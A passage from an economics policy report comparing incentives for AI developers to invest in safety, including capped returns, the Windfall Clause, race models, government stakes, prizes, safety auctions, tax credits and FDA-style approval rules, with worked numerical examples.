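Suppose a success would always reach the limit. Investors in the one-in-ten case can then expect the 22 times they need only if they think the company is at least 80% likely to meet the testing condition, since ten plus 80% of the other fifteen is 22. They would have to ask about testing before investing, and a developer with a poor record would struggle to raise money.

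The condition has to penalize developers for releasing a model that failed its tests, not for the failure itself, or they would avoid any test they might fail. The design has no effect at a company whose success would pay less than ten times the investment. It is also slow, because investors may not reach the cap until years after a careless release.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a contract that many companies could sign at once, long before any of them had a serious prospect of extremely large profits. Each company would commit to donating part of any such profits it earned. The proposal measures "extremely large" against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax bands, each donation rate applies only to the profit within its band.

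| Yearly profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Their example is a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit. Because the top rate is 50%, a company keeps at least half of any extra dollar it earns.

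Signing looked cheap in 2019, when O'Keefe and colleagues estimated its expected cost to the company at $649 million in present value. They assumed a 1% chance of such profits and discounted future payments at about 10% a year. A rate of exactly 10% gives a figure nearer $1 billion. Both figures are of the same order as the $414 million that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

The odds look different today. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. To earn 12% a year on $1 trillion from steady profits alone, shareholders would need $120 billion a year. World output is now more than $110 trillion, so donations would begin at annual profits of a little over $110 billion. Shareholders are therefore already paying for profits near that level. But a company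 that passed it would owe only 1% of the excess, and the 20% rate would not apply until it earned more than $1.1 trillion a year. Such a contract seems unlikely to put off many investors.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better overall than a contract to donate them, and would let signatories off if the combined burden of tax and donations became too heavy. But a contract needs the consent of only a few companies rather than a political majority, and its money can cross borders, whereas most tax revenue stays in the country that collects it. They also argue that American company law allows such a contract, because courts judge a donation by what directors could expect when they agreed to it. That favours signing early, since a board that waits until the profits are in sight would be giving away a far larger sum.

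Enforcement is harder, because a company could use accounting tricks to move its profits elsewhere or refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting can prevent much of the profit shifting, but concede that the clause alone probably cannot stop a company from refusing to pay.

### Whether sharing profits makes a race safer

The Windfall Clause was mainly a plan to spread wealth. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether it would also make developers more careful. They built on a 2016 model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, each company has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would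 leave every company with nothing.

If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The authors call e enmity: at e = 1, losing is as bad for a company as a disaster, and at e = 0 it does not mind who wins. When every company knows the others' capabilities, the leader picks a safety level of

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second company. If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader chooses full safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

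Now suppose the winner donates a share τ of the prize. Companies value the donations too, though less than their own profits. Bova and colleagues write d for how bad it is, from a company's point of view, that money goes to these causes: at d = 0 it values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps, and at d = 1 a donated dollar is worth nothing to it. Losers benefit from the donations as much as the winner does, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. Enmity falls to

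e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

If the winner donates half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.28. Safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. The leader also gains. Its chance of getting the prize rises from 40% to 72%, while the prize's value to it falls from 1 to 0.9, so its average payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65.

Bova and colleagues found that companies would often want to join. In a typical two-company race, both would agree to give away the entire prize if d was no more than about 0.4. More competitors, closer capabilities or more enmity between them made the race more dangerous and joining more attractive. Companies that signed early would rarely want to leave after learning who was ahead, though the leader would often want to renegotiate for a smaller donation.

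These results depend on donations far larger than O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. Their 2060 company would give away about 10% of its profit, which in the example above reduces the chance of disaster only from 60% to 56%. The results also depend on the companies caring where the money goes. If d is 1, the clause makes the prize smaller but leaves safety unchanged, because the winner also loses less in a disaster. In the earlier example of the skipped tests, a smaller prize made the developer more careful because the developer stood to lose a fixed $500 million. A smaller prize would not make it more careful if it could lose only the prize.

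The model assumes that every company signs, that the winner pays, and that a disaster hurts all of them equally. Real developers also disagree about how likely a disaster is, and one that thinks the risk is negligible has no safety reason to join. The model is reasonable evidence that sharing can reduce the pressure to race, but it does not show how much a realistic clause would reduce it.

### Shares and conditions in return for public money

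Governments can set terms for their own money without anyone's consent. The US Commerce Department did so in 2023, when it invited companies to apply for grants under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises American chip factories. A company that received more than $150 million had to share with the government part of any returns that exceeded its own projections by an agreed margin. It would owe at most 75% of the grant.

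A rule like this takes only part of any returns above those investors were counting on. Its weakness is that the company writes the projections. A high forecast makes the company less likely to ever have to share its returns, although it also makes the company look less in need of a grant.

In August 2025 the government took shares instead, acquiring about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. It agreed not to take a board seat, and the deal ended the profit-sharing terms on Intel's earlier grants. Shares put no upper limit on what the public can gain, but they lose value if the company does badly. In June 2026, Mint reported that OpenAI was in talks with the Trump administration about a government stake, on terms that neither had disclosed.

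A stake in a developer does not give the government any test results, and it could make the government a worse regulator. If releasing a model would add $20 billion to a company's value, a government with a 10% stake would gain $2 billion by allowing the release. The Delaware agreement requires directors to ignore financial interests when they decide about safety, and a government shareholder could apply the same rule to its regulators to reduce this conflict of interest.

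Governments could also give grants or computing time only to developers who run specified tests and disclose the results. A developer will accept if the support is worth more to it than what it would spend on testing and lose from a bad result. This gives governments more influence over universities and startups than over the largest companies. An offer of $100 million in computing time would be less than 0.05% of what Anthropic already has to pay its cloud suppliers, and would be unlikely to persuade it to accept a test it expected to fail.

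### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Subsidised computing can affect safety even without any conditions. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race. Spending on safety lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone. For each developer,

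performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds against a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine to one, or a 10% risk. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more computing. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable.

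Suppose computing gets cheaper and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and capabilities. The odds against disaster are then multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds fall from 9 to about 7.6, and the risk rises from 10% to nearly 12%. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to 10.7 and the risk falls to 8.5%. Jensen and colleagues found the same dividing line when identical developers compete, in that cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if it is smaller. A general computing subsidy is therefore a good idea only if safety work can keep up with capabilities.

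Subsidising one developer is more complicated, because its rivals respond. In the model, a subsidy large enough to put the rivals out of contention always made the outcome safe, because the favoured developer no longer had to race and could spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy could make the outcome less safe. The authors caution that the result for large subsidies fails if developers value reaching advanced AI sooner for its own sake, and a government might have other reasons not to create a monopoly.

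In Jensen and colleagues' model, subsidizing the more careful developer reliably improves safety only when one developer believes safety is expensive, the other thinks it is almost free, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the careful developer is only somewhat more careful, helping it often lowers safety. Its rival falls behind and cuts corners to catch up, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for the extra risk. Helping the less careful developer can be safer, because a lead reduces the pressure on it to cut corners. This happened under many settings when Jensen and colleagues defined the careful developer as the one that expected to lose more from a disaster.

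These results come from solving the model for many combinations of numbers, not from a mathematical proof. The sign of the main result depends on how quickly safety improves with computing, and the researchers had little evidence on that. The developers in the model also care about safety only because they would lose the prize, or worse, in a disaster. A developer that valued safety for its own sake might use a subsidy differently. The model is more useful for showing that helping the more careful company does not necessarily improve safety than for deciding which company a government should fund.

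Paying only for safety work may not solve the problem, because developers can easily move computing power between uses. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 6 for safety. If a government gives it 4 more units that it may use only for safety tests, the developer can move 4 of its own units from safety to performance. It would still do 6 units of safety work, but it would have a more capable model. To prevent this, the government would have to set a minimum for the developer's total safety spending or require a result that an outsider can check. Jensen and colleagues suggest future research on the second kind of contract, in which a developer commits to a certain level of safety in return for cheaper computing.

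## The view that developers should be paid for verified safety

Under pull funding, the government pays a developer only after an independent party has confirmed the safety result, so the developer cannot take money for safety work and move its own computing power to other work. Supporters think penalties can stop known harms but are a poor way to get new safety methods. They also expect rewards to meet less political resistance than penalties.

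In *Safe AI Made in the EU* (2024), Rehse, Valet and Walter, economists at the German research institute ZEW, argue that generative AI needs a technological breakthrough to become safe. Even a model trained on all of Wikipedia is not guaranteed to give accurate answers, and they doubt that safeguards added afterwards can fully make up for this. They divide a government's options into banning, taxing and rewarding. The EU's AI Act mostly bans and taxes, if liability for damage counts as a tax. The EU also spends money on AI, but mainly on computing power, data and wider adoption. The economists accept that bans and taxes could lead to breakthroughs too, since the first company to meet a strict standard would have a market advantage.

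The case for rewards is stronger when competitors can copy a discovery. Suppose a new training method would cost $100 million to find and would save each of five developers $40 million in fines. Together they would save $200 million, but no developer will fund the search alone, and each would rather wait for another to find the method. A prize of a little over $60 million would make the search worthwhile for a single developer.

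Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, makes the political argument for rewards in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026). He observes that American policymakers see AI as a race with China and resist anything that might slow their own companies. A senator could support a tax credit without arguing for restrictions on those companies. Arbel adds that nobody yet knows enough about AI safety to write good mandates, so rewards could pay for the research that later rules will need. His example is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars. But Volvo did this without a subsidy, so the example is better evidence that a company can lead on safety than that governments can pay companies to do so.

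### How large a reward has to be

A reward changes a developer's behaviour only if

reward × (chance of passing with the safety work − chance of passing without it) > cost of the safety work

If $50 million of work raises the chance of passing from 60% to 90%, the reward must exceed $50 million divided by 0.3, or about $167 million, because the developer already had a 60% chance of winning it and the work adds only 30 percentage points. At that reward, the government pays $150 million on average, three times what the work costs.

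| Chance of passing without the work | Chance with the work | Smallest reward | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | $167 million | $50 million |
| 30% | 60% | $167 million | $100 million |
| 60% | 90% | $167 million | $150 million |
| 85% | 90% | $1 billion | $900 million |

Each row assumes the work costs $50 million. Rewards are therefore good value for results that nobody is likely to reach without them, and very poor value for tests that most developers already pass.

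Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it took in $167 million about every day and a half. A reward of that size can still matter, because a profitable opportunity is worth taking however large the company is, provided that the cost in the formula includes everything the company gives up. Delay could easily be the largest part of that cost. If the safety work also delayed a release by a month, and the company lost $300 million of profit as a result, the cost would rise to $350 million and the smallest reward to nearly $1.2 billion.

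Staff and computing power are also scarce, even at companies with plenty of money. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but Arbel reports that the team got only 1% to 2%. He concludes that a subsidy should aim to change where the next team of engineers or cluster of chips goes. On this view, a reward should be measured against what the same people and chips would have earned on another project.

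### The ZEW milestone programme

Rehse and colleagues propose a series of prizes for milestones that the EU would define, with advice from a board of experts on the targets, measurements and prize amounts. A milestone might be a certain level of factual accuracy when the user asks for accurate answers. The model would also have to perform well on other tasks, because a model that produced nothing would be safe but useless. Testers would try to make the model misbehave, and members of the public would compare its ordinary answers with those of other models without knowing which model wrote which. Companies, universities and other institutions could enter, using any method.

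The economists want safety research to become as predictable as research on capabilities. Developers were able to raise billions of dollars because they had shown that models improve fairly steadily with more data and computing power. If a series of milestones helped someone find a similar pattern for safety, developers could plan their safety spending in the same way. Nobody can be sure that such a pattern exists, but the EU would pay only for milestones that someone reached.

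Only the first developer to reach a milestone would get the money. Rehse and colleagues don't defend this rule, but it has clear advantages. The government knows its maximum payment in advance, and it doesn't pay companies that merely copied the winner. Suppose five equally good developers would each have to spend $50 million. Each has a one in five chance of coming first, so the prize must be at least $250 million for them to break even on average, and the government gets five attempts for that one payment.

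The rule also has drawbacks. A developer that puts its chance of coming first at 5% would need a prize of $1 billion, so it would probably stay out. A developer that finishes a week late with a better method gets nothing, although it can compete for the next milestone. The prize also gives the losers no reason to use the winner's technique in their own products. The economists suggest that the EU could require the winning models to be open, which would spread the technique. Opening the models would also let anyone modify them, including their safeguards.

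The prize should be no larger than needed to get enough developers to compete, but only the developers know how large that is, and they have a reason to exaggerate. To get honest answers, Rehse and colleagues would adapt a survey method called choice-matching. Developers would first register for the programme. Officials would then ask a random selection of them what smallest reward would make them try to come first, and how much they would pay for an advanced computer chip. Ideally, each developer would have to buy chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. The method assumes that developers who need larger rewards also value chips more, because their plans use more computing power.

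A developer might need $200 million and value a chip at $40,000. If it answers honestly, the officials match it with a similar developer, and it pays about what the chips are worth to it. If it claims to need $300 million, they might match it with a developer that would pay $50,000 a chip, and it would lose $10 million on an order of 1,000 chips. But if the exaggeration raised the prize by $50 million and the developer had a one in four chance of winning, it would gain $12.5 million on average, which is more than it would lose on the chips. The officials would then have to make it buy more chips so that exaggerating didn't pay.

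Rehse and colleagues say that the opposite happens to a developer that asks for too little. But in this example, the developer would gain by paying perhaps $30,000 for chips worth $40,000 to it. The main deterrent is that a low answer might reduce the prize. A developer's answer about chips also sets the price for a competitor, so the developer can exaggerate without losing anything itself. The economists acknowledge that respondents might misunderstand the method or collude, and collusion would be easy among a handful of frontier developers.

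Officials would set the prize after seeing all the answers. If four developers asked for $100 million, $150 million, $200 million and $400 million, a prize of $200 million should attract three of them. When in doubt, the economists would rather pay too much than too little. This preference is reasonable if safe AI is worth far more than the prize, and it makes the survey's weaknesses less serious.

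### An auction for safer models

A milestone programme requires the government to guess what developers can achieve. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the regulator compare models with one another instead. The regulator sets a minimum safety score, and the law forbids the release of any model that scores below it. Each developer decides how much to spend on safety and submits its model. The regulator then pairs the passing models at random. Both developers in a pair may release their models, but the developer whose model scores higher also gets a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.

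The spending on safety is the bid. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get their bids back. With a minimum score and no premium, each developer would spend exactly enough to pass, which Bornstein and colleagues write as p. With a premium, a developer that values it at v should spend

bid = p + v × F(v) − (the area under F between 0 and v)

F(v) is the share of competitors that value the premium at less than v. Developers that value the premium more bid more, so F(v) is also the chance of winning. If every developer follows this formula, none can do better by changing its own bid. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

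Suppose the competitors' valuations are spread evenly between zero and $100 million. In millions of dollars, the extra spending is then v² / 200.

| Value of the premium to the developer | Chance of winning | Spending above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 20% | $2 million |
| $60 million | 60% | $18 million |
| $100 million | 100% | $50 million |

A developer that values the premium at $60 million gets $36 million from it on average and spends $18 million trying to win it. If it spent more, the extra chance of winning would be worth less than the extra cost. Across all developers, the premium is worth an average of about $33 million each, of which about $17 million goes to additional safety spending and the rest is profit.

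Random pairing can be unfair because the two safest models might be paired, and one would lose. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times and dividing the premium in proportion to wins, or simply paying by rank, so that the developer in the middle gets half the premium.

The researchers checked the formula with 100,000 simulated contests, in which they changed a developer's bid by up to 50% either way. The developer always did best with the bid the formula recommended. In the model, the auction increased participation by about 15% and average spending on safety by about 20%, compared with a minimum score alone. No company took part, and the 20% figure measures spending rather than safety.

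The comparison also favors the auction, because only the auction pays developers a premium. It shows that added money attracts developers, but not that an auction is a better way to spend it than a grant. In this model, higher participation also means more AI models reach the market. For AI models that could harm outsiders, this is an improvement only if the minimum score is high enough.

The auction rests on the assumption that developers can buy safety and that a higher score always costs more. To test this, Bornstein and colleagues trained programs to classify faces by gender and measured how far the error rates differed between racial groups. As the share of minority-group faces in the training data rose from 5% to 50%, the measured gap fell at every step, from 22.55 to 9.38. Extra data costs money, so the assumption holds in this case. But balancing a dataset is a well-understood fix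 for a well-defined problem, and nobody can yet buy measured amounts of protection against a model that deceives its testers. The researchers also assume that the regulator and the developers test on similar data, and that one number can combine every kind of safety.

The formula relies on developers valuing the same premium differently, which is truer of faster approval than of cash. But faster approval would give the winner a head start, and in Jensen and colleagues' race model, help for the more careful developer often led its rival to take less care. A strict minimum score would limit that reaction.

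### Tax credits, user credits and government purchases

The American proposals mostly use the tax system. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) estimates that AI laboratories spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capabilities for every dollar they spend on safety. The paper proposes a tax credit for safety research, which would make that research more profitable without making other research less so. According to TaxProf Blog, the credit would cover work such as alignment research, which tries to make systems behave as their developers intend, and tests of resistance to attack. It is modeled on an existing tax credit for drugs that treat rare diseases.

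A credit can change which project earns a developer the most. Suppose a dollar of safety research earns $1.00 through fewer accidents and a better reputation, while a dollar of capability research earns $1.20. A 25% credit cuts the cost of that safety research to 75 cents, so the developer earns $1.33 for each dollar of its own money, more than it would from capability research. If capability research earned $2.00, the credit would have to exceed 50% to make safety research the better choice. At frontier developers, where revenue depends on new models, a modest credit may therefore change only decisions that were already close.

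Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) sets out a similar plan in more detail. The advocacy group wants a 25% tax credit for developers that spend more on safety and security research than they did the year before, publish their findings, and maintain a public risk management policy. The credit would expire after ten years. In March 2025 the group began pressing Republicans to include it in a budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) explains that the United States already subsidises research of all kinds through a 20% credit or a simpler 14% one. Safety research may already qualify for these subsidies, so the new credit would have to add to them.

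Requiring developers to spend more on safety than they did the year before keeps the government from paying for work they would have done anyway, but it also creates problems. A developer that raises its safety budget from $200 million to $300 million qualifies once, and has to spend even more the next year to qualify again. A developer that alternates between $200 million and $400 million qualifies every second year, though it spends the same on average as one that holds steady at $300 million.

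These credits are push funding, because they pay for research whether or not it makes any model safer. Auditors verify only the spending, which makes a credit easier to administer than a prize and suits it to early research whose results nobody can specify in advance. A developer without taxable profits would have to wait for its money unless the government paid the credit in cash.

Arbel also wants to reward users. A business that chose an AI service with a safety certificate might get a tax credit worth 10% of what it paid. Certifiers would assess qualities that customers may not otherwise pay for, such as resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse, and would update their criteria once or twice a year. A foreign developer that wanted its American customers to get the credit would have to meet the same criteria.

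A credit for customers who buy certified services could involve far more money than a prize. If business customers provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, a 10% credit on their purchases would have been worth about $2.6 billion. A developer would be reluctant to lose its certificate while its rivals kept theirs. But most of the money would go to customers who would have bought a certified service anyway, and developers could capture some of it by raising their prices.

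Arbel would give companies with a good safety record priority in federal contracts, quicker security clearances and access to government data for safety research. He also suggests a presidential medal for about three organisations a year. An existing American award for quality in business carries no prize money, yet an official analysis put its benefits at about 820 times its costs. Arbel also points to a federal scheme that recognises workplaces for safety, whose members have injury rates about half the industry average. Neither figure is strong evidence, because well-run companies are the most likely to enter.

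### Paying in instalments and asking for money back

A model can pass its tests and still fail a year later. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects. A government could also hold back part of a reward until the model has been in use for some time.

Delaying a reward until after the test can tie it more closely to safety work. Suppose that 5% of the models that pass after the $50 million of safety work later show a serious failure, compared with 30% of those that pass without it. The chance of passing and then avoiding a serious failure is 85.5% with the work and 42% without it. The work raises the developer's chance of earning the reward by 43.5 percentage points instead of 30, so a reward of $115 million is enough. If the developer has to wait three years and its cost of capital is 12%, the reward must rise to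 $161 million. The government would then pay $138 million on average, compared with $150 million for a reward that depended only on the test.

Small developers would find it hard to wait for payment, because they need money to fund the work. Rehse and colleagues' series of milestones helps them, since they are paid for each milestone before the next begins. For large developers, paying at once and demanding repayment after a failure gives the same incentive as delaying payment, as long as the company can still repay. The company might be bankrupt after a disaster, so it would be safer to keep the last instalment in a separate account.

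Both arrangements give developers a reason to hide failures. A company that would lose $80 million by reporting an incident may decide that the incident was not serious. The contract would have to define failure precisely, give an outsider the power to investigate, and make concealing a failure cost the company much more than reporting it.

### Paying companies not to do harm

Many people will object on principle to paying companies to avoid harm that they should not cause anyway. There is also an economic objection, which is that rewards can make an individual model safer and still draw companies into projects that are not worth doing. The coding project described at the start of the report earns its investors $10 million and exposes other people to an expected loss of $50 million. If $20 million of safety work would remove the danger, a developer that had to pay for the expected harm would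 do better to drop the project, because making it safe would cost more than it earns. That is the right decision, leaving aside what the customers gain. If the government instead offered $30 million for a safe version, the developer would go ahead and make $20 million.

Governments can reduce this problem by requiring a minimum level of safety without paying for it and rewarding only safety beyond that level, as the auction does. They can also pay for discoveries that other developers can use, as they pay for other research.

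Rewards have one advantage over penalties that the objection leaves out. A penalty cannot take more than the company owns. Suppose a developer with $10 billion faces a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million, and no fine after the event can raise it, so the company would not spend $50 million to remove the danger. A reward can make up the difference because it is not limited by what the company owns. An approval rule, or a charge collected before release, could also make up the difference without paying the company.

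### Relabelled capability research

Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful, so developers could claim credits for research they wanted to do anyway. Arbel calls this the most serious objection to research subsidies, and notes that scores on many safety tests rise with general capability. He replies that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would gain them little and risk their reputations. He and Eyal-Cohen also propose audits.

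The reply answers the worry that companies would divert new money, but they could relabel existing research without an elaborate scheme. A company that already spends $1 billion on research could call a quarter of it safety research and claim a 25% credit on that part, worth $62.5 million. Broad definitions make this easier. The eight areas that Americans for Responsible Innovation would support include data privacy and effective collaboration between people and AI, both of which help companies sell products. The rule about exceeding last year's spending would not stop a company that relabelled its research for the first time. The publication requirement would help more, because outside researchers could see what the money had paid for.

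Prizes avoid the accounting problem, since the government doesn't need to know what a developer spent or why. But they depend entirely on the test, and a developer can raise its score without making its model safer.

### Safety that customers already pay for

Businesses don't want a chatbot that insults their customers or gives them false legal advice, so they will pay for one that does neither. If the market already rewards safety, public money may just replace private money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this with a model of one AI developer that sells to several competing businesses.

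His example is a group of travel agencies that use the same model to answer customers. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies decide how much further training to pay for. Accidents cost the agencies money, and each additional piece of training data prevents fewer accidents than the one before. The developer suffers no direct loss from accidents but can charge more for a safer model.

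Competition made the agencies spend more on safety than would have maximised the industry's total profit, because each wanted an advantage over the others. The developer could still spend too little. Suppose $10 million of training would save ten agencies $1.5 million each, or $15 million in total. If the developer could recover only half of that in fees, it would lose $2.5 million, so it would not do the training. The agencies would be better off paying for the work jointly, but separate negotiations don't lead to that.

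A subsidy could fill this gap, but in Tsoy's model its effect depends on who receives it. As long as the agencies pay for some safety training themselves, they do less of it when they get a safer AI model. A subsidy to the developer may therefore leave total safety unchanged, while a subsidy to the agencies increases it. A subsidy to the developer reliably helps only when the agencies have stopped doing their own training. Fines and minimum standards increase safety spending or leave it unchanged, at no cost to the public budget, but they reduce profits and could discourage businesses from using AI.

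The model covers ordinary errors that hurt a paying customer's business. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and his main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers from accidents. If criminals use an AI agent to attack a hospital, the hospital has no fee to negotiate because it is not the agent's customer. The objection therefore applies most strongly to rewards for qualities that buyers notice, including factual accuracy, which is Rehse and colleagues' own example of a milestone. It applies much less to rewards for preventing cyberattacks or the misuse of biology, where the victims are usually not the customers.

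### When rewards work better than penalties

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of incentive in a model of a technology race. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skips them and moves s times as fast. The winner gets a large prize, but a team that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy earns the most.

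The outcome depends on the risk of disaster. When a team without precautions moves 1.5 times as fast, the model has three zones.

| Risk of disaster without precautions | Best for the teams as a group | What teams end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skipping precautions | Skipping precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Taking precautions | Skipping precautions |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Taking precautions |

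In general, the boundaries are at 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). Incentives are most useful between them, where every team would be better off if all were careful, but a careless team beats a careful one.

Han and colleagues let careful teams give up some of their own speed either to slow down a careless rival or to speed up a careful one. In the middle zone, penalties reduced careless behaviour at least as well as rewards in most cases, even when the punishing team lost as much speed as its rival. Rewards did better only when they were large and very efficient, for example when a team gave up 1.5 units of speed to give another team 3. In the low-risk zone, strong penalties slowed down development that was worth the risk, whereas rewards did not. The researchers conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that penalties may work better once it is clearly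 high.

This supports rewards less than it appears to. In the model, rival teams provide the incentives, not a government, and the reward is extra speed, not money. A disaster also hurts only the team that causes it. Suppose it also did outsiders harm equal to H times what careful teams would have earned. Taking precautions would then be best overall, counting outsiders, once the risk exceeded (s − 1) / (s + H). With s at 1.5, raising H from 0 to 5 lowers that threshold from 33% to about 8%. Strong penalties would then do good over most of the range in which Han and colleagues found them harmful, and a government unsure of the risk would have much less reason to prefer rewards.

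## The view that permission to sell should depend on testing

Rewards large enough to change a frontier developer's plans would cost a government a lot of money. Supporters of an approval rule argue that governments already control access to the market, which is a larger reward than any prize. Under such a rule, a developer could sell a model only if it passed the tests, so everything the model would earn depends on passing.

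The developer in the earlier example could raise its chance of passing a test from 60% to 90% with $50 million of safety work, but needed a prize of more than $167 million to make that worthwhile. If passing let it sell a model that would bring in $2.2 billion of profit, the extra 30 percentage points would be worth $660 million to it. The government would have to pay for a regulator, but not for a prize.

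Fines are a weaker threat than refusing permission to sell. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology companies often treat fines as another item in the yearly budget. By contrast, a drug company that cannot satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot sell its drug.

An approval rule costs the treasury little, but customers miss out on savings while a model is reviewed. If the model would save them $4 billion a year, a six-month review costs them $2 billion, and this loss appears in no government budget. The rule is worth having only if it prevents more harm than the delays cause.

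### How approval changes what developers do

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a combination of two powers. The regulator can require a company to test its product, and can use the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. A government could have one power without the other, by requiring tests but only publishing the results, or by licensing companies without looking at any tests.

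Under an approval rule, the developer pays for the tests, submits the evidence, and starts earning revenue only if the regulator accepts it. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the developer would need for its own purposes, so the developer tests more than it otherwise would. It also follows the regulator's methods, because results from other methods may not count. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from these experiments, not from the decision itself.

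The regulator also has influence over products it has not yet seen. Drug companies earn more from their newest products than from old ones, so even a profitable company needs a steady supply of approvals. A good reputation with the regulator can improve its chances of approval and shorten the wait. Frontier developers have a similar reason to protect their reputations, since they also depend on frequent releases. A startup with only one model to sell has less to gain from the regulator's long-term trust.

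Supporters want companies to produce the evidence before they sell because they have less reason to do so afterwards. The FDA often asks for further studies once a drug is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later.

### Where the comparison with medicines holds

Approval works for medicines partly because of conditions the FDA did not create alone. Carpenter and Ezell compare these conditions with those in frontier AI.

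| What approval needs | New medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A registered molecule | A model that people can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Companies the regulator can identify | Sponsors that apply for approval | A few well-known developers, perhaps more if training gets cheaper |
| Tests that measure the risk | Long experience with harms such as liver damage | Few established measures of catastrophic risk |
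| Testing that outsiders can observe | Registered trials involving hospitals and outside scientists | Uneven disclosure by developers |
| A way to detect unapproved products | Insurers, doctors and drug enforcement agencies | Large training runs that computing suppliers can notice |

The first condition causes trouble because an AI model can change after approval. A customer might retrain it on new data or give it access to software that makes it more dangerous. Reviewing every change would overwhelm the regulator, but if no changes were reviewed, a developer could get a harmless version approved and then alter it. The regulator would have to decide which changes are large enough to need a new review. Combining reports from thousands of users would also be harder, because they may not all be using the same product.

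An AI model can also be dangerous before it goes on sale. A drug that never reaches the market usually goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, therefore suggested that governments might license the development of frontier models as well as their release.

Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for, and trials involve enough patients to estimate how often those harms occur. AI developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to regulators' stress tests of banks, which can miss scenarios nobody has thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

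Oversight also takes a lot of people. Carpenter and Ezell point out that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that banks give regulators hundreds of measurements every quarter. No agency has nearly as much information about AI developers. A company with cloud contracts as large as Anthropic's could not easily hide its training, but a small group that modifies an openly available model would be much harder to find.

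Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to approval are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they do not call it impossible. The FDA's powers took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect and remove drugs only after they were on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove that drugs work followed in 1962. Governments could likewise start with reporting duties and add a veto once the tests improve. But, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, the worst harms might come before the regulator has finished learning.

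### Why approval or testing alone can fall short

Even if a regulator could measure every harm perfectly, an approval rule might not produce the right models. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, showed this with a model of one developer and N households. The developer charges customers everything its AI is worth to them, so its revenue R equals their total benefit. A release also does harm h to every household and to the developer itself. The developer wants to release the AI if

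R ≥ h

but the release is good for society only if

R ≥ (N + 1) × h

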